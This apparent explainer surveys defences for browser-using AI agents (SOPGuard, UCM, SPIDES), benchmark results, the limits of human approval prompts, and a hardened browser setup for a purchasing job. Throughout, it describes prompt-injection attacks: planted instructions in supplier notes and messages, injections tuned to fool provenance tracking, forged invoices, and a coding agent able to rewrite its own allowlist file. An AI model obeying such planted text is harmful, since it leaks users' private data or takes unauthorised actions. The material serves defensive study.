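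1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin. This produced entries 1 and 2.
2. After each response, SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which new facts the response contains and which entries they came from. A new fact gets the origins of all its sources, so entry 3 has two.
3. Just before the agent types "118", SOPGuard looks the text up. If it finds no matching entry, the model has to work out the sources again.
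4. SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the origin of the page. Since the billing site and the catalogue differ, it holds the entry and displays a pop-up that names both. The agent can type the number only if the user clicks "Approve".

Labeling every new text with all the origins in the history would be simpler, but it would raise a false alarm almost every time the agent typed something late in a long job. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how well the model identifies the real sources. With data from up to 10 origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 scored at least 0.955 on a scale where 1 means the predicted and correct sets of origins always match. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate, so SOPGuard may miss leaks or raise too many false alarms with a weaker model.

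On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the rate of cross-origin leaks in BrowserOS to zero, both with planted instructions and with private data in frames. It had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. Across four benchmarks and three models, no average score changed by more than 1.2 percentage points, and paired t-tests over five runs found no significant difference. Five runs could miss a small loss, but a large one is unlikely. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra model calls cost money.

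SOPGuard's zero leak rate isn't guaranteed, because it relies on a model that has read the attacker's page. Wang and colleagues wrote injections that also tried to make the model name that page as the only source of the stolen data. Handwritten injections barely raised the leak rate, while those that another model had improved over many attempts raised it slightly.

None of the five detectors that the same study used to scan pages for planted instructions was reliable, though scanning would be simpler than tracking where data came from. For example, WebSentinel missed almost no injections but flagged 44% of clean Google Forms pages.

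SOPGuard can also catch false data being entered into "billing". If the agent tried to enter a bank account number from a supplier forum, the origins would differ and the user would see a warning. But if the false number came from an invoice on the billing site itself, the origins would match, so the user would see no warning. SOPGuard also doesn't check whether a planted note influenced a click on "Approve".

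### Hiding what strangers wrote

To stop attacks within a site, the software has to distinguish the site owner's text from text that other people posted there. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called UCM that does this. The site owner marks the untrusted parts of each page, such as reviews and comments, and the software replaces them with numbered placeholders before the agent's model sees the page.

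If the agent needs information from a hidden review, it can query a quarantined model, which reads the text but can't control the browser. The answer has to be true or false, a number, a date or one of at most 10 options that the agent listed in advance. The quarantined model could return 4 for "How many days did delivery take?", but it couldn't pass on an instruction to open another site. If a task needs free text, the user has to approve the exact words first.

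In a test on GitLab, strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence and never with UCM. On 10 purpose-built websites, the agent completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

An attacker can still cause a wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden, so the agent asks of each one, "Is this project name dotfiles?", and stops at the first yes. If an attacker's project comes earlier in the list and its text makes the quarantined model answer yes, the agent sends the invitation from the wrong project. In "billing", a supplier's note could similarly cause a false yes to "Does this invoice match the order?"

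UCM also doesn't control where private data goes. The invoice number comes from the billing site's owner, so UCM leaves it visible, and the agent can type it into any form.

### SPIDES and its two labels

SPIDES, the defence by Zverev and colleagues, addresses both problems by giving each element of a page an integrity label, either Trusted or Untrusted, and a list of permitted readers. The readers can be the user and particular origins. "Public" means that anyone may read the element.

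When the agent combines data, the result can go only to readers who had access to all of it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software stops the agent from sending the reply to Marco on its own.

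SPIDES needs a list of origins that the user trusts to label their pages correctly. It treats everything from other origins as Untrusted and Public, and it assumes that the user has accounts only on the trusted origins.

SPIDES also labels the interaction history, which starts as Trusted and Public. In the rules below, I and R are an element's integrity and readers, I_h and R_h are those of the history, and I_a and R_a are those of the data the agent passes to an action. The symbol o is the origin the action targets.

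```
Hide an element if      (I_h = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_h ⊈ R
After revealing it      I_h becomes Untrusted if I = Untrusted
                        R_h becomes R_h ∩ R
Trusted action          I_h = Trusted and I_a = Trusted
Permitted flow          o ∈ R_a ∩ R_h
```

SPIDES hides an element if revealing it would make the history's label stricter. The agent can still ask to see it, but the label then becomes stricter and never relaxes. The agent can also pass hidden text to a quarantined model. Unlike UCM, SPIDES hides that model's answer too, so the answer can be free text.

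The trusted-action rule requires that nothing untrusted has influenced the action. The permitted-flow rule requires that the target site may read everything that could be in the data. Which rule applies depends on the action:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read a page or switch tabs | Always allowed |
| Type text or choose an option without submitting it | Either rule is enough |
| Click, submit or open a page on a trusted origin | Trusted action |
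| Click, submit or open a page on another origin | Either rule is enough |
| Run JavaScript | Always blocked |

If an action fails the check, SPIDES asks the user. The rule for clicks is stricter on trusted origins because the agent may be logged in there, and a click could use the account. On other sites, the main danger is that the agent sends private data. SPIDES allows such a transfer if the history is still Trusted, because no attacker could have requested it.

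### An invoice page worked by hand

Suppose the billing site is on the user's trusted list and labels an invoice page like this:

| Element | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Invoice" and the "Approve" button | Trusted | Public |
| The invoice number, 118 | Trusted | The user and the billing site |
| The supplier's note | Untrusted | The user and the billing site |

The history is still Trusted and Public when the agent opens the page. SPIDES hides the number because the history's readers include people who may not see it. It hides the note for the same reason and also because the note is Untrusted. The model receives:

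```
- heading "Invoice [var_1]" [ref=e1]
- paragraph "[var_2]" [ref=e2]
- button "Approve" [ref=e3]
```

At this point, the agent could click "Approve" without asking the user. An instruction in the supplier's note couldn't cause this, because the model hasn't been given the note. But the model could still make this mistake on its own, and SPIDES wouldn't catch it.

The user has asked the agent to check the invoice and then request a quote from the catalogue site, which isn't on the trusted list:

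| What the agent does | The history's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the invoice number | Trusted; the user and the billing site | Allowed |
| Opens the catalogue's quote form | Trusted; the user and the billing site | Allowed as a trusted action |
| Reveals the text on the form | Untrusted; the user and the billing site | Allowed |
| Tries to type 118 into the form | Unchanged | Asks the user |

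The last row fails the trusted-action rule because the history is now Untrusted. It also fails the permitted-flow rule because the catalogue site isn't a permitted reader.

SPIDES would ask even if the agent typed only "paper". Once the model has seen the invoice number, SPIDES treats anything the model writes as text that could contain or depend on it. SOPGuard would probably let "paper" through, because it tries to trace each piece of text. SPIDES therefore distinguishes less precisely than SOPGuard between the things the model writes, though more precisely between the parts of a page.

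This caution can catch leaks through clicks. If the agent learned the company's 60-day payment terms in "billing" and then tried to click through to the matching enquiry page on a new supplier's site, SPIDES should ask the user, even though the click contains no private text. SOPGuard checks only what the agent types, so it would miss this leak.

However, when the agent returns to "billing", every click there needs approval. An agent that kept one interaction history all week could reach this state as early as Monday morning. Starting a new history for each task resets the label.

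### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet to compare the defences. It consists of 28 linked test websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, with correct labels on the 16 that the user trusts. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are designed to leak data, and half to make the agent do something unauthorised.

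In 50 of the attacks, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's actions as soon as a planted instruction reached the agent's model. The researchers did this so that the results wouldn't depend on how well a model resists prompt injection. In the other six attacks, which used false data, the models made their own choices.

The ranges below cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Some figures combine results that the paper lists separately by type of task or attack.

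| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% to 95.7% | 58.2% to 91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | 58.2% to 93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6% to 6.8% | 42.9% to 67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% |

UCM stopped every planted instruction, and all its failures involved false data. SPIDES completed more tasks than UCM with every model. With Opus 5.5, SPIDES also completed more than the undefended agent, partly because it hid passwords and phishing messages that would have triggered the model provider's safety filter. SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

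The test makes SOPGuard look worse than it would in ordinary use. Real models ignore many planted instructions, and 26 of the attacks were within a single site, which SOPGuard doesn't try to stop. The test also favours SPIDES by giving it perfect labels.

SOPGuard prompted users for approval an average of 0.22 times per completed task, compared with 1.84 times for SPIDES. If the purchasing job consisted of 50 such tasks, it would trigger about 11 prompts with SOPGuard and 92 with SPIDES.

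These totals compare defences that protect against different things. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, suggest measuring how many tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals. Zverev and colleagues used this measure after adding enough approval requests to SOPGuard and UCM to make them as strict as SPIDES. With at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than either SOPGuard or UCM on every model.

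### Is the same-origin policy the right model?

Two MicroNet cases support the argument by Zverev and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary for agents.

In the first case, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard required no approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address because the site was allowed to read it. But the agent also had to click "Save changes", which needed approval because the message had by then made the history Untrusted. The simulated user refused, so the attack failed every time.

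In the second case, the user asked the agent to check a discount on one website against the regular price on another. The agent had to carry the product's name between the sites, which was harmless. SOPGuard still asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in only four.

The first case is strong evidence that checking origins isn't sufficient. The "mail" tab has the same problem. The second case is weaker evidence that the policy isn't necessary. SOPGuard only delayed a harmless transfer, and across all tasks it interrupted the user much less often than SPIDES.

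SPIDES can also miss leaks within a single site. Its labels name websites as readers, so they can't distinguish a private field from a public one if the same site may read both. In the recovery-email case, SPIDES prevented the leak only because an untrusted message had influenced the agent. If the user had asked for new profile text and the model had included the address by mistake, the history could still have been Trusted, in which case SPIDES would have allowed the leak.

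### Who would write the labels?

SPIDES depends on labels that ordinary websites don't yet provide. If the company's invoicing service has no labels and the user adds it to the trusted list anyway, SPIDES treats every element on it as Trusted and Public. A supplier's note then reaches the model as trusted text, and the agent may type the invoice number into any form.

Leaving the service off the list doesn't help much. SPIDES then treats the notes as Untrusted but still treats the invoices as Public. It also treats the user as having no account there, so after reading a malicious note, the agent could click "Approve" without asking. Without labels, SPIDES can't protect the "billing" tab whether or not the service is on the list.

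Zverev and colleagues compare labelling pages to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do. Nikolić and colleagues marked the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site. For their GitLab test, they added the labels with a proxy, a program between the browser and the website. A company could use a similar proxy to label its own invoicing service, but it would have to update the rules whenever the pages changed.

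A model can also suggest the labels. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from a page so that an attacker couldn't influence the model, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the untrusted parts from the structure alone. It missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled just one malicious issue description as trusted, the attack success rate against UCM rose from zero to about 6%. The model labelled only integrity, while SPIDES requires information about who may read each element.

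Labeling is more advanced in the tools that agents use instead of web pages. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server, which can mark issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for rules based on these labels. The labels don't help an agent that reads the same issue in a browser.

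### How much protection does an approval give?

The zero attack rate for SPIDES also depends on an ideal user. The simulated user refused the attackers' requests in the security test and approved everything in the test of ordinary tasks. Real people sometimes approve an attacker's request or refuse a legitimate one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the results to promote its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but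 real users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts.

A better approval prompt can help users catch unsafe actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user wanted to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices, but the agent had copied the full rows into the attachment. The recipient and file name looked normal, so a conventional prompt gave the volunteers little reason to object.

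| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of where the data came from and would go | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from displaying more information. The summary may have reduced mistakes further, but the study was too small to be sure. The volunteers may also have been more alert than someone who sees one attack a week, because half of the requests were unsafe. Yet even with the best prompt, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. If SPIDES relied on people like these, some of the attacks it stops by asking the user would succeed.

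Asking less often should also help. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask the user to approve a text instead of each action based on it. If an email contains a 10-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once, and the agent can then complete all 10 items without asking again. In one benchmark, an older agent with similar security rules needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals.

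Approving a whole text can also be riskier, because a user who overlooks a planted line in a long email approves that line too. Whole-text approval suits short texts that the user can read completely, like the order list that "suppliers" passes to "billing". For a single transfer, the prompt should include what the software has recorded about the data. "Send 118, from an invoice on billing.example, to catalogue.example?" gives the user a much better chance of noticing a leak than "Allow the agent to fill in this form?"

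## Choosing a setup with current tools

Few websites publish the labels or sitemaps that the strongest defences need, so most users must isolate sessions with the settings their tools already offer. They choose whose logins the agent starts with, how long it keeps them and which sites it can reach.

### Defaults in autumn 2026

The table compares seven tools. Two of them, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, are the personal agents from the memory tests and can also run a browser. Claude for Chrome is now called Claude in Chrome.

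The OpenClaw entries come from OpenClaw's *Browser configuration*, the Hermes Agent entries from Nous Research's *Browser Automation*, and the Claude entries from Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* and *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Playwright's *Configuration* lists the site limits for its command-line tool.

| Tool | Logins at the start | Site data | How long it lasts | Limits on sites | As of |
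|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright's command-line tool | None | Separate for each named session | Until the browser closes | Optional lists of allowed and blocked origins | 23 Nov 2026 |
| agent-browser | None | Separate for each named session | Until the browser closes, usually after an idle hour | Optional allowlist and action policy | 25 Nov 2026 |
| dev-browser | None | Separate from the user's Chrome | Pages stay open between scripts | None among its listed features | 2026 |
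| OpenClaw | None | One profile for the agent, separate from the user's | Stays on disk | Blocks private network addresses; public sites are open | Sept to Nov 2026 |
| Hermes Agent | None | Separate for each named session | Until the agent replies, or two idle minutes | Public sites are open | 2 Dec 2026 |
| Cloudflare's browser tools | None | Shared by all conversations in one browser | Until ten idle minutes pass | Optional allowlist | 16 Nov 2026 |
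| Claude in Chrome | The user's | Shared with the user | As long as the user's own logins | Asks before opening financial sites; blocks a few categories | 24 Nov 2026 |

Of the seven tools, only Claude in Chrome starts with the user's logins, because it works in the user's own browser. None of them restricts the agent to chosen public sites by default, so if the user logs in to the billing site and changes nothing else, the agent can read a forum and approve invoices in the same browser.

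Some of the optional limits are also weaker than they look. Playwright merges its settings from a file in the home directory, a file in the project folder, environment variables and the command line, with each overriding the one before. If the user sets the allowed origins in the home directory file, the project file can replace them, and a coding agent may be able to write that file. Setting `PLAYWRIGHT_MCP_ALLOWED_ORIGINS` as an environment variable prevents this. The command `playwright-cli config-print` shows the merged settings.

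OpenClaw's `allowedHostnames` setting mainly makes exceptions to the block on private addresses, so it may not keep the agent off other public sites. According to OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, the filter also misses some traffic, including redirects, the first request from a pop-up and requests from service workers. Controlling everything the browser sends requires a proxy or another filter outside the browser.

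Hermes Agent, by contrast, lets its browser open private addresses when it runs on the user's own computer, such as an office router's settings page or a test server, because the agent's terminal could reach them anyway. The agent controls the browser by running Python that the model writes. This Python runs on the user's machine without a sandbox like dev-browser's, so a misled agent might read the user's files, even though a new session starts with no logins.

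Sessions can also lose their isolation if calls omit the session name. In Hermes Agent, each named session has its own browser, but all calls without a name share one, so two subagents that both omit the name could work in the same account.

The dates in the table matter because defaults change. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, records that versions before 2026.4.14 allowed the browser to open private network addresses by default. A company that installed OpenClaw in March and never updated it would still have that default, not the one in the table.

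### An agent-only browser or the user's own

Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser or a minimal browser engine. This prevents two of the four violations described earlier, at least for the user's everyday accounts. The agent can't bring private data from those accounts into the conversation (CTX_IN) or change what the user's browser stores (REV_CTX_IN).

The other two remain possible. The agent can still read a planted comment and send out whatever it knows, though it knows less.

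The drawback of a separate browser is that the agent loses the user's logins. If the user logs in to an account again for a task, that account is as exposed as before. But if the user's Chrome is logged in to 40 sites and the agent's browser to only two of them, the separate browser protects the other 38.

An agent-only browser is also one more browser to update. Trail of Bits found that many browsers with built-in agents run Chromium versions that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. OpenClaw partly avoids this problem by using the user's existing copy of Chrome, Brave or Edge. Hermes Agent normally installs its own Chromium, so the user has to keep Hermes itself up to date.

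One reason to use a real profile is convenience. The user doesn't have to sign in again, and the agent can continue on a page the user already has open. A scheduled job can also use a site where the user logged in days ago.

A second argument is that some websites reject automation. According to OpenClaw's *Browser login*, automated logins often trigger anti-bot defences and can lock the account, and sites are more likely to detect a sandboxed browser. OpenClaw gives no rates, so it's hard to know how often this would interrupt a purchasing job.

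But OpenClaw's remedy is for the user to sign in by hand in the agent's own profile, outside the sandbox. The anti-bot argument therefore supports keeping a long-lasting browser that only the agent uses, with the user logging in manually. It doesn't require giving the agent the profile that is logged in to the user's bank and private email.

Leaving the sandbox has its own drawbacks. OpenClaw's login guide recommends using the host computer's browser for sites that detect bots, but its security guide recommends denying sandboxed agents access to that browser unless the user trusts them. If a catalogue blocks sandboxed browsers, the user could look up the prices by hand or choose another catalogue. Webmail is harder to replace, so allowing the agent to use the host browser makes more sense there.

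### Ways to share real logins

OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes two built-in ways to reach the user's signed-in Chrome, called `user` and `chrome`. With `user`, Chrome displays a prompt when the agent connects, so someone has to be at the computer. With `chrome`, the agent works through an extension without this prompt, so it can work while the user is away.

OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* describes the `user` mode as riskier than the agent's own profile because the agent can act in the user's accounts. The `chrome` mode gives the same access without the prompt. Its extension can expose either all ordinary tabs or only those in a selected group, and OpenClaw recommends all tabs when a user first connects a personal browser. Exposing only a group would keep the agent out of a bank page the user has open outside that group. The agent would still share the user's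 cookies, though, so it could be logged in if it opened the bank's address in one of its own tabs.

Hermes Agent can copy the user's profile instead, if the user turns this on. It copies the cookies again each time it starts a new browser, so if the user logs in to their bank in the morning for their own use, the agent could have that login by the afternoon. Nous Research calls the feature a "convenience, not an isolation boundary".

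By default, the copy comes from whichever profile the user opened last. The user can instead create a Chrome profile that is logged in only to the purchasing accounts and set `real_profile_pin` to its folder name. If that folder doesn't exist, the agent gets an empty browser rather than a copy of the wrong profile.

Hermes Agent also has a password vault that fills in a login only if the page's origin matches the saved one, so a fake billing page at another address wouldn't get the password. The vault hides the password from the model, but the agent's Python code can request all the browser's cookies, so the model could still read the session cookies that the login creates.

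Claude in Chrome is designed to use the user's browser, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still recommends a separate profile without sensitive accounts. It also strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, which would rule out the "billing" tab. In most current versions, Claude works without asking about each step, and an automatic check reviews its actions.

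Anthropic reports that, in an internal test of known techniques, attacks on Opus 4.8 with the extension's safeguards succeeded less than 0.08% of the time. At a rate of 0.08%, the earlier calculation gives about a 1.6% chance that at least one of 20 planted texts works, though an attacker with a new technique might succeed more often.

### Browsers built into desktop apps

Anthropic and OpenAI now also offer agent-only browsers that need no setup. Anthropic added one to Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, in August 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it was on by default. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* recommends this browser for jobs such as collecting invoices from a supplier's website, and the Chrome extension for work on a page the user already has open. ChatGPT's desktop app has a similar browser with its own site data, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in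 browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

Users can import logins into the Cowork browser. At launch, the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user added them. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site in the list was selected by default, with sensitive sites labelled and listed first. A user who accepts the whole list gives the separate browser most of the logins that made the ordinary browser risky.

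The Cowork browser also keeps logins for later tasks. If the user signs in to the billing site for Tuesday's invoices, an unrelated task on Friday can use the same login on that computer.

### Identity and work in BrowserAct

BrowserAct, another command-line tool for agents, has useful terms for these choices. Its *Concurrency & Isolation* defines a browser as an identity, made up of cookies, a profile, a network address and the technical details that sites use to recognise it. A session is a workspace for one task, with its own tabs, current page and sequence of commands. Each session belongs to one browser, and a browser can have several sessions.

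According to BrowserAct, this model lets agents run several tasks "without mixing state". That holds when each task has its own browser, but sessions that share a browser also share its cookies.

Suppose the company has a northern and a southern branch, and the billing site remembers the selected branch in a cookie. Two sessions on the same browser prepare invoices:

1. The session "north" selects the northern branch. The site stores `branch=north`.
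2. The session "south" selects the southern branch. The site changes the cookie to `branch=south`.
3. The page in "north" hasn't reloaded, so it still displays the northern branch. The agent fills in an invoice there and clicks "Save".
4. The browser sends the invoice with `branch=south`, and the server files it under the wrong branch.

Every command went to the right tab and neither session touched the other's page, but the data that the site stored in the browser was not kept separate. BrowserAct lists cookies and login state as shared in this arrangement, so its general claim is too broad.

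Separate browsers would fix the problem in this example, because each would keep its own `branch` cookie. If the site stored the selected branch in the user's account on its server, the agents would need separate accounts or have to take turns.

The distinction is still useful for planning a job, provided the user chooses the identities first. It also helps in understanding other tools' terms. Cloudflare's tab scopes separate work within one identity. OpenClaw calls any browser connection a "profile", so its `openclaw` profile is the agent's identity and its `user` profile is the user's own.

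### The finished setup for the three tabs

The purchasing job needs three identities. The setup below uses agent-browser because its allowlists, action policies and confirmations can all apply to a single session.

| Choice | "suppliers" | "mail" | "billing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | None | A purchasing mailbox that no other account uses for recovery | One that can prepare payments, but can't approve them, change bank details, grant access or register webhooks |
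| Browser context | The default context of its own browser | The default context of its own browser, with a visible window | The default context of its own browser, with a visible window |
| Lifetime | One research task | Monday to Friday | One batch of invoices |
| Sites | Chosen catalogues and forums, and the servers they need | The webmail site | The invoicing site |
| Interaction history | New for each research task | New for each check of the inbox | New for each batch |
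| Approvals | Every entry in a form | The user types and sends all replies | Every upload; the user approves payments from another account |

The commands to start the browsers are:

```
agent-browser --session suppliers --allowed-domains "*.catalogue.example,images.example" --action-policy ~/policies/suppliers.json --confirm-actions fill open https://catalogue.example
agent-browser --session mail --headed --allowed-domains "*.mail.example" --action-policy ~/policies/mail.json open https://mail.example
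agent-browser --session billing --headed --allowed-domains "*.billing.example" --action-policy ~/policies/billing.json --confirm-actions upload open https://billing.example
```

All three policy files allow reading, clicking and closing the browser. Those for "suppliers" and "billing" also allow filling in forms, and the one for "billing" allows uploading files. None allows JavaScript, since a script could get around part of the allowlist.

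The `--headed` option opens a visible window where the user can sign in by hand, even though the policy for "mail" stops the agent from typing. agent-browser also exempts visible browsers from the one-hour idle limit, so the mail login can last all week without a saved profile or state file, neither of which works with an allowlist. The user has to sign in again if the computer restarts, and probably also after adding a site to the allowlist, because that change restarts the browser.

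The user signs in three times a week, once for "mail" and once for each billing batch on Tuesday and Friday. After each batch, the user logs out of the site and then closes "billing" so that its visible window doesn't stay open over the following nights.

Three agents do the work, each with its own interaction history and memory. The surrounding software chooses the session name for every command. It also prevents the models from using the approval command, and they have no terminal on the same computer. "Suppliers" passes on only the short order list described earlier.

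| Choice | What it blocks | What it costs | What risk is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted accounts | Approving a payment or redirecting it to a new bank account | A second billing account, and the user's time | The user approves a bad payment that the agent prepared |
| Separate browsers | Using the billing login from a supplier's page | More memory and three sign-ins a week | Two agents can still change the same record on a server |
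| Short lifetimes | Using an old billing login in a later task | Another sign-in for each batch | "Mail" stays logged in overnight |
| Allowlists | Sending data straight to an unlisted site | Upkeep when a site adds a new server | The agent can still send data to a listed catalogue |
| Separate histories | Passing invoice details to suppliers, or forum text to "billing" | The agents can't use each other's findings freely | A false price can still enter the order list |
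| Approvals | Unnoticed form entries and uploads | Many prompts, with the user at the desk | The user approves one out of habit |

The approvals require more of the user's attention than the table suggests. `--confirm-actions fill` holds each field for separate approval, so six quote forms with five fields each would produce 30 prompts. Each prompt expires after 60 seconds, so it would make sense for the agent to request all the quotes at a fixed time of day, or for the user to fill in the forms from a list the agent prepares.

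The mail policy also has a gap, because some webmail sites accept a web address that opens a new message with the recipient and text filled in. A misled agent could open such an address and click "Send" without typing anything. A mailbox account with read-only access would prevent this, if the mail provider offers one.

### A forged invoice in this setup

Suppose someone emails the company a forged £240 invoice in the name of its paper supplier, with a written instruction to change the supplier's bank account.

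1. The mail agent reads the note. Even if the model follows the instruction, the agent can't open the billing site.
2. The agent reports a new invoice. The user saves the file and gives it to the billing agent.
3. The billing agent reads the same note and tries to change the bank details. The server refuses, because the account doesn't have that permission.
4. The agent prepares a payment of £240 to the supplier's existing bank account.
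5. The user compares the payment with the order list, which gives a price of £220, and calls the supplier.

The attacker can't get the money, because the payment would go to the real supplier. But if the user skipped the comparison, the company would pay an invoice it didn't owe and have to ask for the money back. If the forged amount had been exactly £220, the user couldn't have detected it from the order list, and the company might have noticed only when the real invoice arrived.

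### The same setup in other tools

With Playwright, the user would create three named sessions, each with its own list of allowed origins. Playwright's configuration has no setting for approvals, so the surrounding software would have to request approval before passing on an upload or a form entry.

A developer using Cloudflare would need three separate browsers with different allowlists, since three tab scopes would share their logins. A developer might keep using the deprecated tools for "billing", partly because they can pause a run for approval and the current browser tool can't.

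Hermes Agent would open an empty browser for each of three session names as long as `user_data_dir` stays blank. If the user sets it, all sessions share one profile directory. The company would need a proxy to enforce the site limits, and a container or virtual machine to keep the agent's Python code away from company files.
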